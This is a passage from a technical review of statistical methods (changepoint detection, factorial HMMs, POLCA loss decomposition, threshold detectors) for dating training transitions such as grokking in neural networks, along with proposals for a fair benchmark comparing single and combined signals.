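Other models handle permanent changes directly. *Changepoint detection on a graph of time series* (2021) assumes that the researcher knows which series influence each other and allows linked series to change at different times, up to a maximum lag. In *Network Modeling of Asynchronous Change-Points in Multivariate Time Series*, McKee and Kalli (2025) also estimate the links, using a Bayesian model with an arrow from each leading series to the series that tend to change shortly after it. The model outperformed competing methods in simulations where changes in one series depended on changes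 in another. McKee and Kalli also applied it to earthquake and brain recordings.

For training signals, such a network could show whether probe scores usually change before the loss. But four signals have 12 possible arrows between them, and a run with four boundaries provides at most four examples of each, so estimating them would probably require many runs.

### Grouping signals by their latest change

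A simpler approach is to analyse each signal separately and then decide which of them changed at the same time. Bardwell, Eckley and colleagues (*Most recent changepoint detection in Panel data*, 2016) do this for the last change in each series, to forecast events in a telecommunications network from the data since that change.

For series $i$, they calculate $G_i(r)$, the lowest penalised cost of any division whose last changepoint is at time $r$. They then choose $K$ dates and assign each of the $N$ series to the date with the lowest cost. The number of dates minimises

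$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{r\in R}G_i(r)+N\log_2K+K\log_2T,$$

where $R$ is the set of chosen dates and $T$ the length of the series. The output is a list of dates and the series that belong to each. Unlike a vote, the method compares the full cost curves, so a series with an unclear date can join a group whose date fits it almost as well.

Bardwell and colleagues tested this on 100 series of 500 points, with 20 series sharing each of five final change dates. When the changes were one standard deviation of the noise, grouping found 93% of them and separate analysis found 78%. The dates were off by an average of 0.04 points with grouping and 1.38 with separate analysis. When the changes were only 0.2 standard deviations, each method found just 11%. Grouping did worse than separate analysis when the noise was autocorrelated, with each value carrying over 0.4 of the previous one. It found 21% of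 the changes, and separate analysis found 36%.

The method is less suitable for a handful of training signals. Suppose one of four signals changes early in a run of 400 checkpoints and the other three change late. Adding a second date raises the last two terms by 12.6, whereas giving the early signal an unnecessary second changepoint at the late date adds only about 9 with the penalty that Bardwell and colleagues suggest. The method would therefore report the late date for all four signals, however clear the early change was. This would be a serious problem for a probe score that changes well before the loss. Earlier changes also don't appear in the output, although a researcher could look for them by repeating the analysis on shorter parts of the run.

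### Several hidden sequences in parallel

If three abilities can each be absent or present, an ordinary HMM needs eight states to represent every combination. A factorial HMM has three hidden sequences instead, each with two states. Ghahramani and Jordan developed practical ways to fit such models in *Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (1997).

Each sequence switches according to its own transition probabilities, and the sequences together determine the signals. For $M$ two-state sequences, the vector of signals at checkpoint $t$ is

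$$y_t=\mu+\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m s_{m,t}+\text{noise},$$

where $s_{m,t}$ is 0 or 1, $\mu$ contains the signals' starting levels, and $w_m$ contains the amount by which sequence $m$ shifts each signal. The output includes the probable state of every sequence at every checkpoint. The weights $w_m$ then identify the affected signals. If a sequence has a large weight for a probe score and weights near zero for everything else, its switch marks a change in the probe score alone.

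Three two-state sequences need 6 transition probabilities, while an ordinary HMM with eight states needs 56. For four signals, they need 16 numbers for the mean levels instead of 32. Ghahramani and Jordan measured the benefit on simulated data with four signals, training on 20 sequences of 20 observations. This gives 400 observations, the same as the number of checkpoints in the example run. The table shows the fit in bits per observation relative to the true model, where lower is better.

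| Hidden sequences | States in each | States in ordinary HMM | Ordinary HMM, training data | Ordinary HMM, new data | Factorial HMM, training data | Factorial HMM, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 1.19 | 2.29 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 0.76 | 9.81 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 0.83 | 11.57 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 3 | 243 | −4.80 | 175.35 | 4.23 | 4.49 |

The ordinary HMM increasingly fits the noise in the training data, while the factorial HMM does almost as well on new data as on the training data. The comparison favours the factorial model because a factorial HMM generated the data. It also measures prediction, not whether the fitted sequences match the true ones. All the fitting methods were very sensitive to their random starting values, so two fits to the same training run could divide it into different events. A factorial HMM trained on melodies from Bach's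 chorales predicted new ones much better than an ordinary HMM did, but Ghahramani and Jordan acknowledge that neither model was easy to interpret musically.

The time for an exact fit grows exponentially with the number of sequences. This was a major obstacle in 1997, but with three two-state sequences and 400 checkpoints, each pass takes only about 19,000 basic operations. The shortage of varied runs is a bigger problem. If three abilities always appear in the same order, the network passes through only four of the eight possible combinations of abilities, and an ordinary HMM with four states fits the signals equally well. Only runs in which the abilities appear in different orders can test whether their effects are separate and additive.

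The model also does not represent delays between signals. If two signals respond to the same event at different times, the model must either use two sequences or fit the data poorly between those times. Researchers can reduce the number of weights by deciding in advance which signals each sequence may affect. For example, each probe could depend only on the sequence for its own feature. *Exploiting locality in high-dimensional factorial hidden Markov models* (2019) describes this kind of structure in general form.

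### Splitting the loss instead of merging signals

These methods can label only changes that appear in their input signals, and the average loss can hide many changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits the loss by example and by direction in weight space, using a method called projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA).

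POLCA first chooses a direction at each of a series of checkpoints, taking the one with the highest curvature in the loss and excluding those it has already chosen. It later discards directions along which the average loss rises over training, because these mostly reflect the weights oscillating.

It then estimates how much movement along each direction changed the loss on each example. If the weights move by $\Delta\theta$ between two checkpoints, the contribution of direction $b$ to the loss on example $x$ is approximately

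$$\langle b,\nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b,\Delta\theta\rangle+\tfrac12\lambda_b(x)\,\langle b,\Delta\theta\rangle^2,$$

where $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient of that example's loss and $\lambda_b(x)$ is its curvature along $b$. Calculating every example's curvature would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature of the average loss. Adding up the contributions over training gives a separate loss curve for each example and direction.

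Suppose movement along one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.06, while movement along another raises it by 0.05. The ordinary loss falls by 0.01, but the two POLCA curves show the larger changes. Finally, for each direction, a clustering algorithm groups examples whose curves have similar shapes. Researchers can then inspect each group to work out what the network learned.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a nine-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 digits of the answers, measured changes every 20 steps, and used 50 directions. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by their position in the answer but not by whether they required a carry, while POLCA separated them by both. The table gives the highest share of carries in any cluster, and the share of clusters with a sudden change after step 1,000, when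 the average loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 0.524 | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

With random digits, 45% of additions carry into the tens and 49.5% into the hundreds, so a cluster unrelated to carrying would have a share close to 0.514. POLCA's 0.973 is the best result among clusters from 50 directions, and searching more directions makes an unusually pure cluster more likely. Still, one of the first two directions produced a cluster of carries with a purity of 0.90, so high purity does not depend on searching all 50.

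Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 directions, 22 of which had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for one type of noun phrase and rose for a similar type, so an average over both would hide part of each change.

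The clusters are better evidence of what changed than of exactly when. The researchers date a sudden change by the largest value of

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)],$$

where $f$ is a loss curve and $\Delta$ is 100 steps in the addition experiment. For a loss that falls and then levels off, this is largest at the end of the fall. Unless their code reverses the sign, the dates would therefore be too late for the start of a change, and the 35.5% could include some that began before step 1,000. They also have no independent dates for when the network learned to carry.

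POLCA needs much more data from each run than the other methods. In the addition experiment, tracking 5,000 digits along 50 directions over 500 intervals produces up to 125 million values. The researchers see the Hessian calculations and the need for frequent checkpoints as the main obstacles to using it on large models. A single direction may also mix several concepts.

### Networks that learn several arithmetic tasks

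Networks that learn several tasks at once are a useful test case because researchers can measure test accuracy for each task without finding special directions. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers to calculate $x+y$, $xy$ and $x^2+y^2$ modulo 97. The tasks shared every layer except the last, which had a separate output for each task. Xu dated each task's grokking to the first step at which its test accuracy reached 90%.

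The table shows the dates for all three random seeds at the strongest weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training.

| Seed | Multiplication | Sum of squares | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 |
| 137 | 15,700 | 17,500 | 19,000 |
| 2024 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 |

The order is the same each time, but less regular at weaker weight decay. Of the 15 runs that grokked, six have this strict order, three have ties compatible with it, and six have a different order. Multiplication comes first or ties for first in 14 of the 15. In a two-task version with only addition and multiplication, the average gap was 67 to 200 steps at all but the weakest weight decay. Xu saved checkpoints every 100 or 200 steps, so those gaps are too short to measure reliably.

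Xu also split the curvature by task in the two-task networks and reports that the task with the more negative curvature early in training tends to grok first. This was true for two of three seeds. Multiplication grokked first in all three, so always guessing multiplication would have predicted the order better.

Different combination methods would give different accounts of the three-task runs. The next table is derived from idealised curves, not from an experiment. It assumes that each task's accuracy jumps at the step Xu gives, that all jumps are equally high relative to the noise, and that each run has 400 evenly spaced checkpoints, which are 100 steps apart in the first two runs. The vote requires two of the three signals to change within 1,000 steps of each other. The last column shows a run with weaker weight decay, in which all three tasks grokked at the same recorded step.

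| Method | Seed 42, strongest decay | Seed 2024, strongest decay | Seed 2024, decay 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No boundary | 12,650 | 47,800 |
| Fit with one boundary | 24,800 | 13,000 | 47,800 |
| Subset model | 17,900, 24,800 and 30,500, with one task each | 12,300, 13,000 and 13,900, with one task each | 47,800, with all three tasks |

For seed 42, the vote discards three real transitions because no two are close enough. Widening the window to 7,000 steps would make the result worse, because the vote would then group multiplication with the sum of squares and place a boundary at step 21,350, where no task changes. The one-boundary fit chooses the sum of squares because its transition comes in the middle. The gain from placing the boundary there is $180\delta^2$, compared with $164\delta^2$ at multiplication and $145\delta^2$ at addition, where $\delta$ is the height of each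 jump.

The subset model can keep nearby transitions apart only if the signals are clear. With SUBSET's penalties, the three dates for seed 2024 stay separate only if the jumps are larger than about 1.3 standard deviations of the noise. Accuracy on a large test set easily meets this threshold, but a noisier signal may not.

Under a model that allows lags, seed 42 could show either three events or one event with two delayed responses. Suppose lags can be as long as $w = 126$ checkpoints, enough to cover the whole period, and SUBSET's penalties are combined with the lag penalty of $2\log(w+1)$. The total penalty is then 42.6 for three separate events. For one event, it is 38.0 if the lag penalty applies only to the two delayed signals, but 47.7 if it applies to all three. Fisch and colleagues describe both ways of applying the lag penalty, so the interpretation would depend on a technical choice.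 Comparing runs is more informative. The time from multiplication to addition ranges from 1,600 to 12,600 steps across the three seeds in Xu's table, and the order changes at weaker weight decay. Both facts fit separate events better than one event with a fixed lag.

None of these methods can separate two tasks if every signal describes the whole network. In a small experiment, a one-layer transformer learned addition and multiplication modulo 113. When the training data contained more of one task than the other, the test losses showed the two tasks grokking separately. The LLC rose as the network memorised the data and then declined once, with no separate stage for each task. Spikes in the loss made the curves noisy, and smoothing may have hidden a short gap. A subset model given only that LLC curve would have one decline to label. Estimating the LLC separately on each task's examples might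 reveal two declines.

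## Tests against transitions whose timing is known

Testing whether a combination of signals dates transitions better than the best single signal requires scoring both on the same training runs, with transitions whose timing is known. No published study appears to have done this for neural networks. *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) combines geometric, informational and linguistic signals to find transitions in language models, but it presents the combination as a diagnostic tool, not as an improvement on its best single signal. Existing tests score signals one at a time. They give an idea of how well a single signal can perform and how hard it is to choose the right one in advance.

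### Fifty-three measures on the same transitions

The closest study to a direct test is *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It compares 53 measures that researchers can compute from a network's weights, representations or outputs without knowing how the network solves its task. The study fits a separate Gaussian HMM to each measure and checks how well it recovers the training phases, whereas Hu and colleagues fitted one HMM to 14 metrics together.

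The networks learned modular addition and a new multilingual version of it. In the multilingual version, the share of training data in each language controls how much consecutive transitions overlap. Overlap is common when a network learns several abilities in close succession, but researchers had no controlled benchmark for it.

Recovery was worse for all 53 measures when the transitions overlapped. The three measures most consistently among the best were prediction entropy (how evenly the network spreads its probability over the possible answers), PCA effective dimension (roughly, the number of directions needed to describe how a set of vectors varies) and the LLC. The abstract gives no scores and doesn't mention an HMM fitted to several measures at once, so we can't tell from the ranking whether a combination would have done better.

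Recovery also fell when the researchers fitted the HMM directly to validation accuracy, even though this comes close to giving the model the answer. They take the drop as a hint that the HMM framework itself is limited.

### Why extra signals cannot repair the segmentation model

As an example of what such a limit could look like, suppose a network learns two abilities, and the accuracy of each, measured without noise, rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 60 checkpoints. If the later rise starts 100 checkpoints after the earlier one, the network has one ability without the other for 40 checkpoints, and an HMM can give that period its own state. If the later rise starts after only 20 checkpoints, no such period exists, because the later curve is already at 2/3 when the earlier one reaches 1.

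An HMM with constant means, and the same small spread in every state, puts a boundary where the signals are equally far from the means of the neighbouring states. In the overlapping case, the starting state has mean $(0,0)$ and the best mean for the middle state is $\mu=(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. If $t$ counts checkpoints from the start of the earlier rise, the boundary between these states satisfies

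$$\lVert a(t)\rVert^2=\lVert a(t)-\mu\rVert^2,\qquad a(t)=\left(\tfrac{t}{60},\,\tfrac{t-20}{60}\right),$$

which gives $t\approx23.3$. By symmetry, the other boundary is at 56.7. The two rises are halfway at checkpoints 30 and 50, so each boundary is almost seven checkpoints off, compared with about two when the rises don't overlap. If each state had its own covariance, as in most HMMs, the errors would probably be larger, because the ramps would widen the middle state.

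Ten noiseless copies of each curve would give the same boundaries, since copying multiplies all the distances by the same factor. As with lag, averaging over more signals reduces the random error but not the model's own error. If each is 7 checkpoints with one signal and the random errors are independent, the typical error falls from 9.9 with one signal to 7.8 with four, and cannot fall below 7. A model that allows straight-line changes within a stage would remove the bias in this example using only the two original curves.

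*Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026), a study of conversations, provides some evidence that the choice of model matters this much in practice. It compares a Gaussian HMM with a "sticky" version, which favors staying in the same state. The sticky model switched states a quarter as often and produced just over a tenth as many states lasting a single utterance. The Gaussian HMM had a slightly higher likelihood, so comparing how well the models fit the data would not have revealed its excessive switching.

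The case against the HMM is less certain for the 53 measures. If the validation accuracy was an average over all the languages, it could hide which language the network was learning. Separate curves for each language would then add that information, and combining them might recover some of the lost accuracy. Testing the HMM on those curves would help show whether the signal was weak or the model was unsuitable.

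### One successful setting out of 63

Several studies from 2026 test single signals as detectors of grokking. Most aim for early warning, so they count an alarm as a success if it comes any time before test accuracy rises. This is easier than dating a boundary, but the results still show how much detection depends on the choice of signal and settings.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 97. Fifteen networks grokked. As controls, they trained five more on randomly permuted labels, which a network can memorise but not generalise from. Each detector recorded a signal over a baseline window at the start of training and raised an alarm when the signal later exceeded its baseline average by more than a set threshold. They tried 63 combinations of signal, window and threshold. Only the combination of the gradient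 norm (the overall size of the gradient), a window of 5,000 steps and a threshold of three standard deviations gave an early alarm in every grokking run and none in the controls. The table shows how the results changed with the window.

| Baseline window | Early alarms in grokking runs | False alarms in control runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| 5,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
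| 10,000 steps | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 |

Random alarms are unlikely to explain the result. Even at the most favourable alarm rate, 75%, a detector that raised alarms at random would have about one chance in 77,000 of getting all 20 runs right, or about one in 1,200 if given 63 attempts. But the runs within each group were similar. All the grokking networks reached 95% test accuracy near step 12,600, with a standard deviation of about 300 steps, and the controls learned from different labels. A threshold therefore only has to fall in a gap between two groups of similar curves, and trying 63 settings gives many chances to find one that does. Mehendale and Chopra call the result exploratory.

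Controls can also show that a seemingly reliable signal gives false alarms. The Fourier inverse participation ratio measures how close a network's weights are to single waves, the form they take in networks that have learned modular addition. It gave early warning in all 15 of these runs and in nearly all the transformers that grokked, but it also raised an alarm in every control, including seven transformers that memorised their data and never generalised. Without the controls, it would have seemed an excellent detector with a clear connection to the mechanism.

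### Good scores that depend on the test

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) recorded the log-probability that a transformer gave to the correct answer on 100 fixed examples. They summarised the distribution of these values at each step, then fitted a linear rule for how it changed within a short window. Their signal, a spectral residual, is the rule's error, which tends to rise around the time a network groks.

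On 17 runs with new random seeds, five with grokking and twelve without, the residual had an AUROC of about 0.93. This means that in 56 of the 60 possible pairs of a grokking run and a non-grokking run, the grokking run had the higher score. The 95% interval is 0.75 to 1.00.

The AUROC measures how well runs that grok can be told apart from runs that do not. The results for timing were weaker. The researchers raised an alarm when the residual exceeded ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows. This rule correctly warned of grokking in four of the five runs that grokked, but gave false alarms in six of the twelve that did not. The median warning time was 1,068 steps, with an interval from 142 to 2,426. On 16 runs with other seeds, five of which grokked, the same rule raised no alarms.

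The ranking of the signals depended on the scoring method. On a pool of 22 runs, the highest residual in each run gave an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing, while the total weight norm reached 0.98. When Wang and colleagues used separate runs to set both thresholds to the same false-alarm rate, the residual detected 75% of the grokking runs, but the weight norm produced no alarms and so could not date any transition.

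When the winning measure is chosen after the test, its score also overstates its accuracy. Suppose 53 measures are equally accurate, and the limited number of runs gives each measured score an independent random error of 0.05. On average, the highest score will be about 0.11 above the winner's true accuracy. A new set of runs would remove this advantage, and a different measure would probably win.

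### Signals that fail in a new setting

Some detectors work in every run of one kind and fail in every run of another. In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition with a quadratic activation function, which squares the input to each hidden unit. One signal, a level metric, measured how far the similarities between the network's responses to different inputs departed from a simple uniform pattern. A threshold of 0.075 separated all 15 grokking runs from all 15 controls, and the metric crossed it a median of 84 epochs before test accuracy reached 50%.

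Xu then replaced the quadratic function with ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The level metric was above its threshold at epoch 0 in all 15 runs, because a ReLU network starts far from the uniform pattern. Another detector, which used the slope of a different signal computed from recent weight updates, went from 15 correct detections to none. The networks still grokked, and a predicted repulsion between similar features still appeared in the run Xu checked.

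The level metric's perfect separation was also partly due to the controls, which Xu trained without weight decay. In 60 further runs with other moduli and amounts of training data, the metric always crossed the threshold, at around epoch 11 to 25, even when the networks never grokked. This crossing probably marks the start of feature learning, which many networks reach without later generalising.

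Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports a similar problem across tasks. The share of weight movement along its main direction begins to fall before grokking in modular arithmetic and in a nested-parentheses task. In SCAN, where networks translate commands into action sequences, the share is still rising when the network groks. The signal would therefore peak before grokking in the first two tasks and after it in SCAN.

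A second signal, the commutator defect, measures how much the final weights depend on the order of two training batches. It rose before grokking on all three tasks, in every run where Xu detected an onset, but the time of the rise did not always show when grokking would occur. On the parentheses task at one learning rate, the defect passed its threshold at step 200 with all three seeds, while the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so adding a fixed lag to step 200 could not date all three transitions correctly.

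Thresholds, like signals, can be specific to a task. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports similar critical values for three modular arithmetic tasks but a different one for combining permutations of five objects. On the permutation task, its detector found the change before grokking in only five of ten runs. In the other five, grokking came too soon for the detector's 1,000-step window.

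These failures are the strongest argument for combining signals. A researcher with a new network can't know whether the signal that worked best on earlier networks will still work. Using several signals gives some protection, but only if they fail in different settings.

### A small comparison from published dates

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) is a rare study that shows both outcomes, because it gives the dates from three signals for each of eight runs. The networks learned multiplication modulo 97. Golwala took measurements every 100 steps and dated grokking to the first checkpoint with more than 95% accuracy on held-out data.

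The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) uses activations near the network's output to compare the distance between groups of inputs that have different answers with the spread inside each group. Its alarm went off when the ratio reached 2.5 times its baseline. The weight norm's alarm went off when the norm fell below 75% of its baseline, and the gradient's when a running average of the gradient fell below half its baseline. Golwala fixed these thresholds beforehand using one separate seed.

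ILDR was early in all eight runs, by an average of 950 steps, and the weight norm was late in all eight, by an average of 450. The average gradient ranged from 2,300 steps early to 6,500 steps late, and in three runs its alarm came at the first measurement after the baseline. Golwala did not combine the signals, but the results of simple combinations can be calculated from the published dates. The table shows the average absolute error in steps, before and after correcting each date for that signal's average lag in the other seven runs.

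| Date taken from | Uncorrected error | Error after lag correction |
|---|---|---|
| ILDR | 950 | 243 |
| Weight norm | 450 | 171 |
| Average gradient | 3,463 | 3,871 |
| Mean of all three | 1,162 | 1,329 |
| Median of all three | 650 | 229 |
| Mean of ILDR and weight norm | 250 | 114 |

Neither the mean nor the median of all three signals beats the weight norm. The mean does worse than the median because it does not limit the effect of the erratic signal. Dropping that signal gives the best result in the table. This would not require hindsight, since any seven of the runs are enough to show how erratic the signal is.

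Combining the two remaining signals plausibly helps, but only slightly. In the run where ILDR was earliest, the weight norm was latest, perhaps because that transition took longer, and the average of the two stayed close to the grokking date. After lag correction, however, the combination is closer to the grokking date than the weight norm in only four of the eight runs and farther from it in the other four. The average errors of the combination and the weight norm differ by less than one measurement interval.

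Golwala's test on permutations gave very different results. A larger network grokked at step 20,200, but ILDR signalled the transition at step 5,400, the weight norm at 7,600 and the average gradient at 7,700. A vote with a tolerance window of 2,500 steps would have been unanimous and about 12,600 steps too early. Correcting for the lags seen in the multiplication experiment would not have helped, because the weight norm was late in every run there and the correction would have moved its signal even earlier. This was one run with one seed, but it is a clear case of several signals failing to transfer in the same direction.

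### How exact is the true date?

In tests so far, the true date of a transition has mostly been the step at which test accuracy passes some threshold, but even this can be ambiguous. In one of Xu's runs on the parentheses task, accuracy first reached 98% at step 900 but kept oscillating, and it did not stay there for three consecutive measurements until step 11,900. A detector that placed a boundary at step 1,000 would be 100 steps late by the first rule and 10,900 steps early by the second.

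A network that makes a clean transition also changes in several ways at different times. Mehendale and Chopra followed 29 transformers that grokked on modular addition, with a checkpoint every 250 steps. They used the restricted and excluded losses that Nanda and colleagues introduced to follow the circuit. They also measured the effective rank of the weight matrices, which counts how many directions a matrix uses to a significant extent. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values and $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, it is

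$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right),$$

which equals $k$ for a matrix with $k$ equal singular values and no others. The table gives the average time of each event relative to 95% test accuracy, with standard deviations across runs. The rank is that of one matrix, through which information enters the transformer's feed-forward layer.

| Event | Steps relative to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
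| Restricted loss is halfway down | −1,966 ± 647 |
| Effective rank starts its late fall | −1,888 ± 992 |
| Excluded loss is halfway up | −1,026 ± 646 |
| Test accuracy reaches 95% | 0 |
| Effective rank falls fastest | +905 ± 506 |

The averages span almost 2,900 steps, about a quarter of the time a typical network took to grok. With a tolerance window of 1,000 steps, a signal that tracked the restricted loss perfectly would usually count as a miss and a false alarm if test accuracy were the reference, but would get a perfect score if the restricted loss were. The choice of reference event can therefore determine which signal ranks best.

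Representations can keep changing long after a network generalises. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) audits the common practice of measuring a network's internal structure at the moment of grokking. In networks without attention, the effective rank of the embedding (the matrix that turns input symbols into vectors) kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after test accuracy rose. The rank at grokking was three to five times its final value in these networks, and 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value in transformers.

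A single early measurement can also miss a difference between networks. Truong trained networks with different limits on weight size. Under two neighbouring limits, the effective rank at grokking was about 46 and 48. After much longer training, it had fallen only to 42 in one network but to 12 in the other. The network at 42 had not fully generalised, so the audit excludes such cases before comparing times.

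For the remaining networks, the audit records the onset of grokking separately from the time at which the rank settles near its final value. It also checks that this final value is stable, because in some networks the rank levelled off and then collapsed again much later. If a run ends too soon to give a reliable settling time, the audit marks it as incomplete and assigns no time.

The delay depends partly on the architecture. Adding only layer normalisation to a transformer reduced the share of compression completed by the time of grokking from 0.87 to 0.25. A lag correction estimated without layer normalisation would be wrong for a network that has it.

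A comparison of signals needs separate reference times for when the circuit forms, when test accuracy rises and when compression ends. If the task is to recover each event, a combination of signals that returns one time for all three should score lower.

### What a fair comparison would need

The runs should contain several known transitions, some well separated and some overlapping, with dates based on an understood mechanism where possible. The detectors must not use any measurement that sets a reference date. Researchers should divide the runs by random seed into tuning and test groups. They should also keep some tasks and architectures for the test alone. Otherwise the comparison can't reveal failures like those Xu found with ReLU.

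Each single signal and each combination then gets the same segmentation method and the same number of tuning attempts. Even so, a fair comparison is difficult because a combination has many more ways to fit the tuning runs by accident. Four signals form 11 combinations of two or more, and each can have its own weights, tolerance window and voting rule. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) applies one matched rule to three signals on the same grokking runs and reports how many runs never reach the threshold.

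Detection thresholds can be set using control runs without the transition. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of changes in dialogues with language models, sets thresholds for five detectors using only unchanged dialogues. Each detector gets the most sensitive threshold that keeps its false-alarm rate on those dialogues below a fixed limit. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns after the change. A similar rule for training runs would make the comparison equally strict for every signal and combination.

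The controls should resemble the test runs as closely as possible. Networks with random labels, networks without weight decay, and networks with ordinary settings that happen not to grok can each expose a different kind of false alarm. These networks still memorise their data, so an alarm at memorisation, which comes before grokking, may be correct. Even if none of five controls produces an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% at the same confidence would take 59 controls without an alarm.

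For scoring, each predicted boundary can match at most one true boundary within the tolerance window. With $TP$ matches, $FP$ unmatched predictions and $FN$ missed transitions, the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

A combination of signals that merges two known transitions into one boundary misses at least one of them, even if it dates the other accurately. Researchers should also report the timing error of the matched boundaries, but not by itself, because a detector that reports few boundaries can lower this error by skipping the hard transitions. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) describes the same weakness in early warnings of failure in dialogues and AI agents, where average earliness can improve simply because a detector triggers on fewer cases. One remedy is to count every missed transition as an error equal to the full tolerance window.

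Researchers should calculate these scores for each run before averaging across runs. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), grokking time varied tenfold between network sizes, and averaging the curves at fixed epochs hid a change that was clear when the runs were aligned at grokking.

A reliable result also needs many more runs than most studies have. Suppose that in 15% of runs a combination of signals finds a transition that the best single signal misses, and in 5% the single signal finds one that the combination misses. A standard paired test would need about 155 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Small networks make that many runs practical. For example, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) measures how often a transformer with about 12,000 parameters groks across many seeds.

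A test should compare the combination with two single signals, the one that scored best on the tuning runs and the one that scored best on the test runs. Beating the first would show that combining has practical value. The second is harder to beat because choosing a signal by its test score favors lucky scores. Suppose ten signals and a combination all have a true F1 score of 0.80, and their measured scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten signals will then score about 0.88 on average, so the combination will usually score lower even though it is equally good. Scoring that signal again on fresh runs would show how much of its lead was luck.

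Finally, researchers should remove one signal at a time from the combination and repeat the test. If the score changes much only when they remove the LLC, the combination adds little to the LLC alone and takes more computation. It also makes sense to remove related signals as a group, because removing one of two similar signals can leave the score almost unchanged even when the information they share matters.

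Existing studies already supply many of these parts:

| Part of the comparison | Where it exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions with controlled overlap | *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* | A combination scored on the same runs |
| One segmentation method for many signals | The same study, with 53 measures | A model that can handle overlapping changes |
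| Thresholds fixed on separate runs | Golwala, with one seed | Equal tuning on many seeds |
| Controls without grokking | Mehendale and Chopra; Xu | Enough varied controls to measure low false-alarm rates |
| Uncertainty and false alarms reported with timing | Wang and colleagues | A larger set of test runs |
| Separate dates for grokking and compression | Truong | Scores for combined signals against each date |

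No study in the table removes signals one at a time from a combination or compares the combination with both alternatives. The multilingual addition task would be a good place to start, because researchers could reuse the single-measure HMMs as baselines. They would need to add a joint model of several measures, and a version that allows gradual change within a stage, to help tell whether a poor result came from combining signals or from ignoring gradual change.
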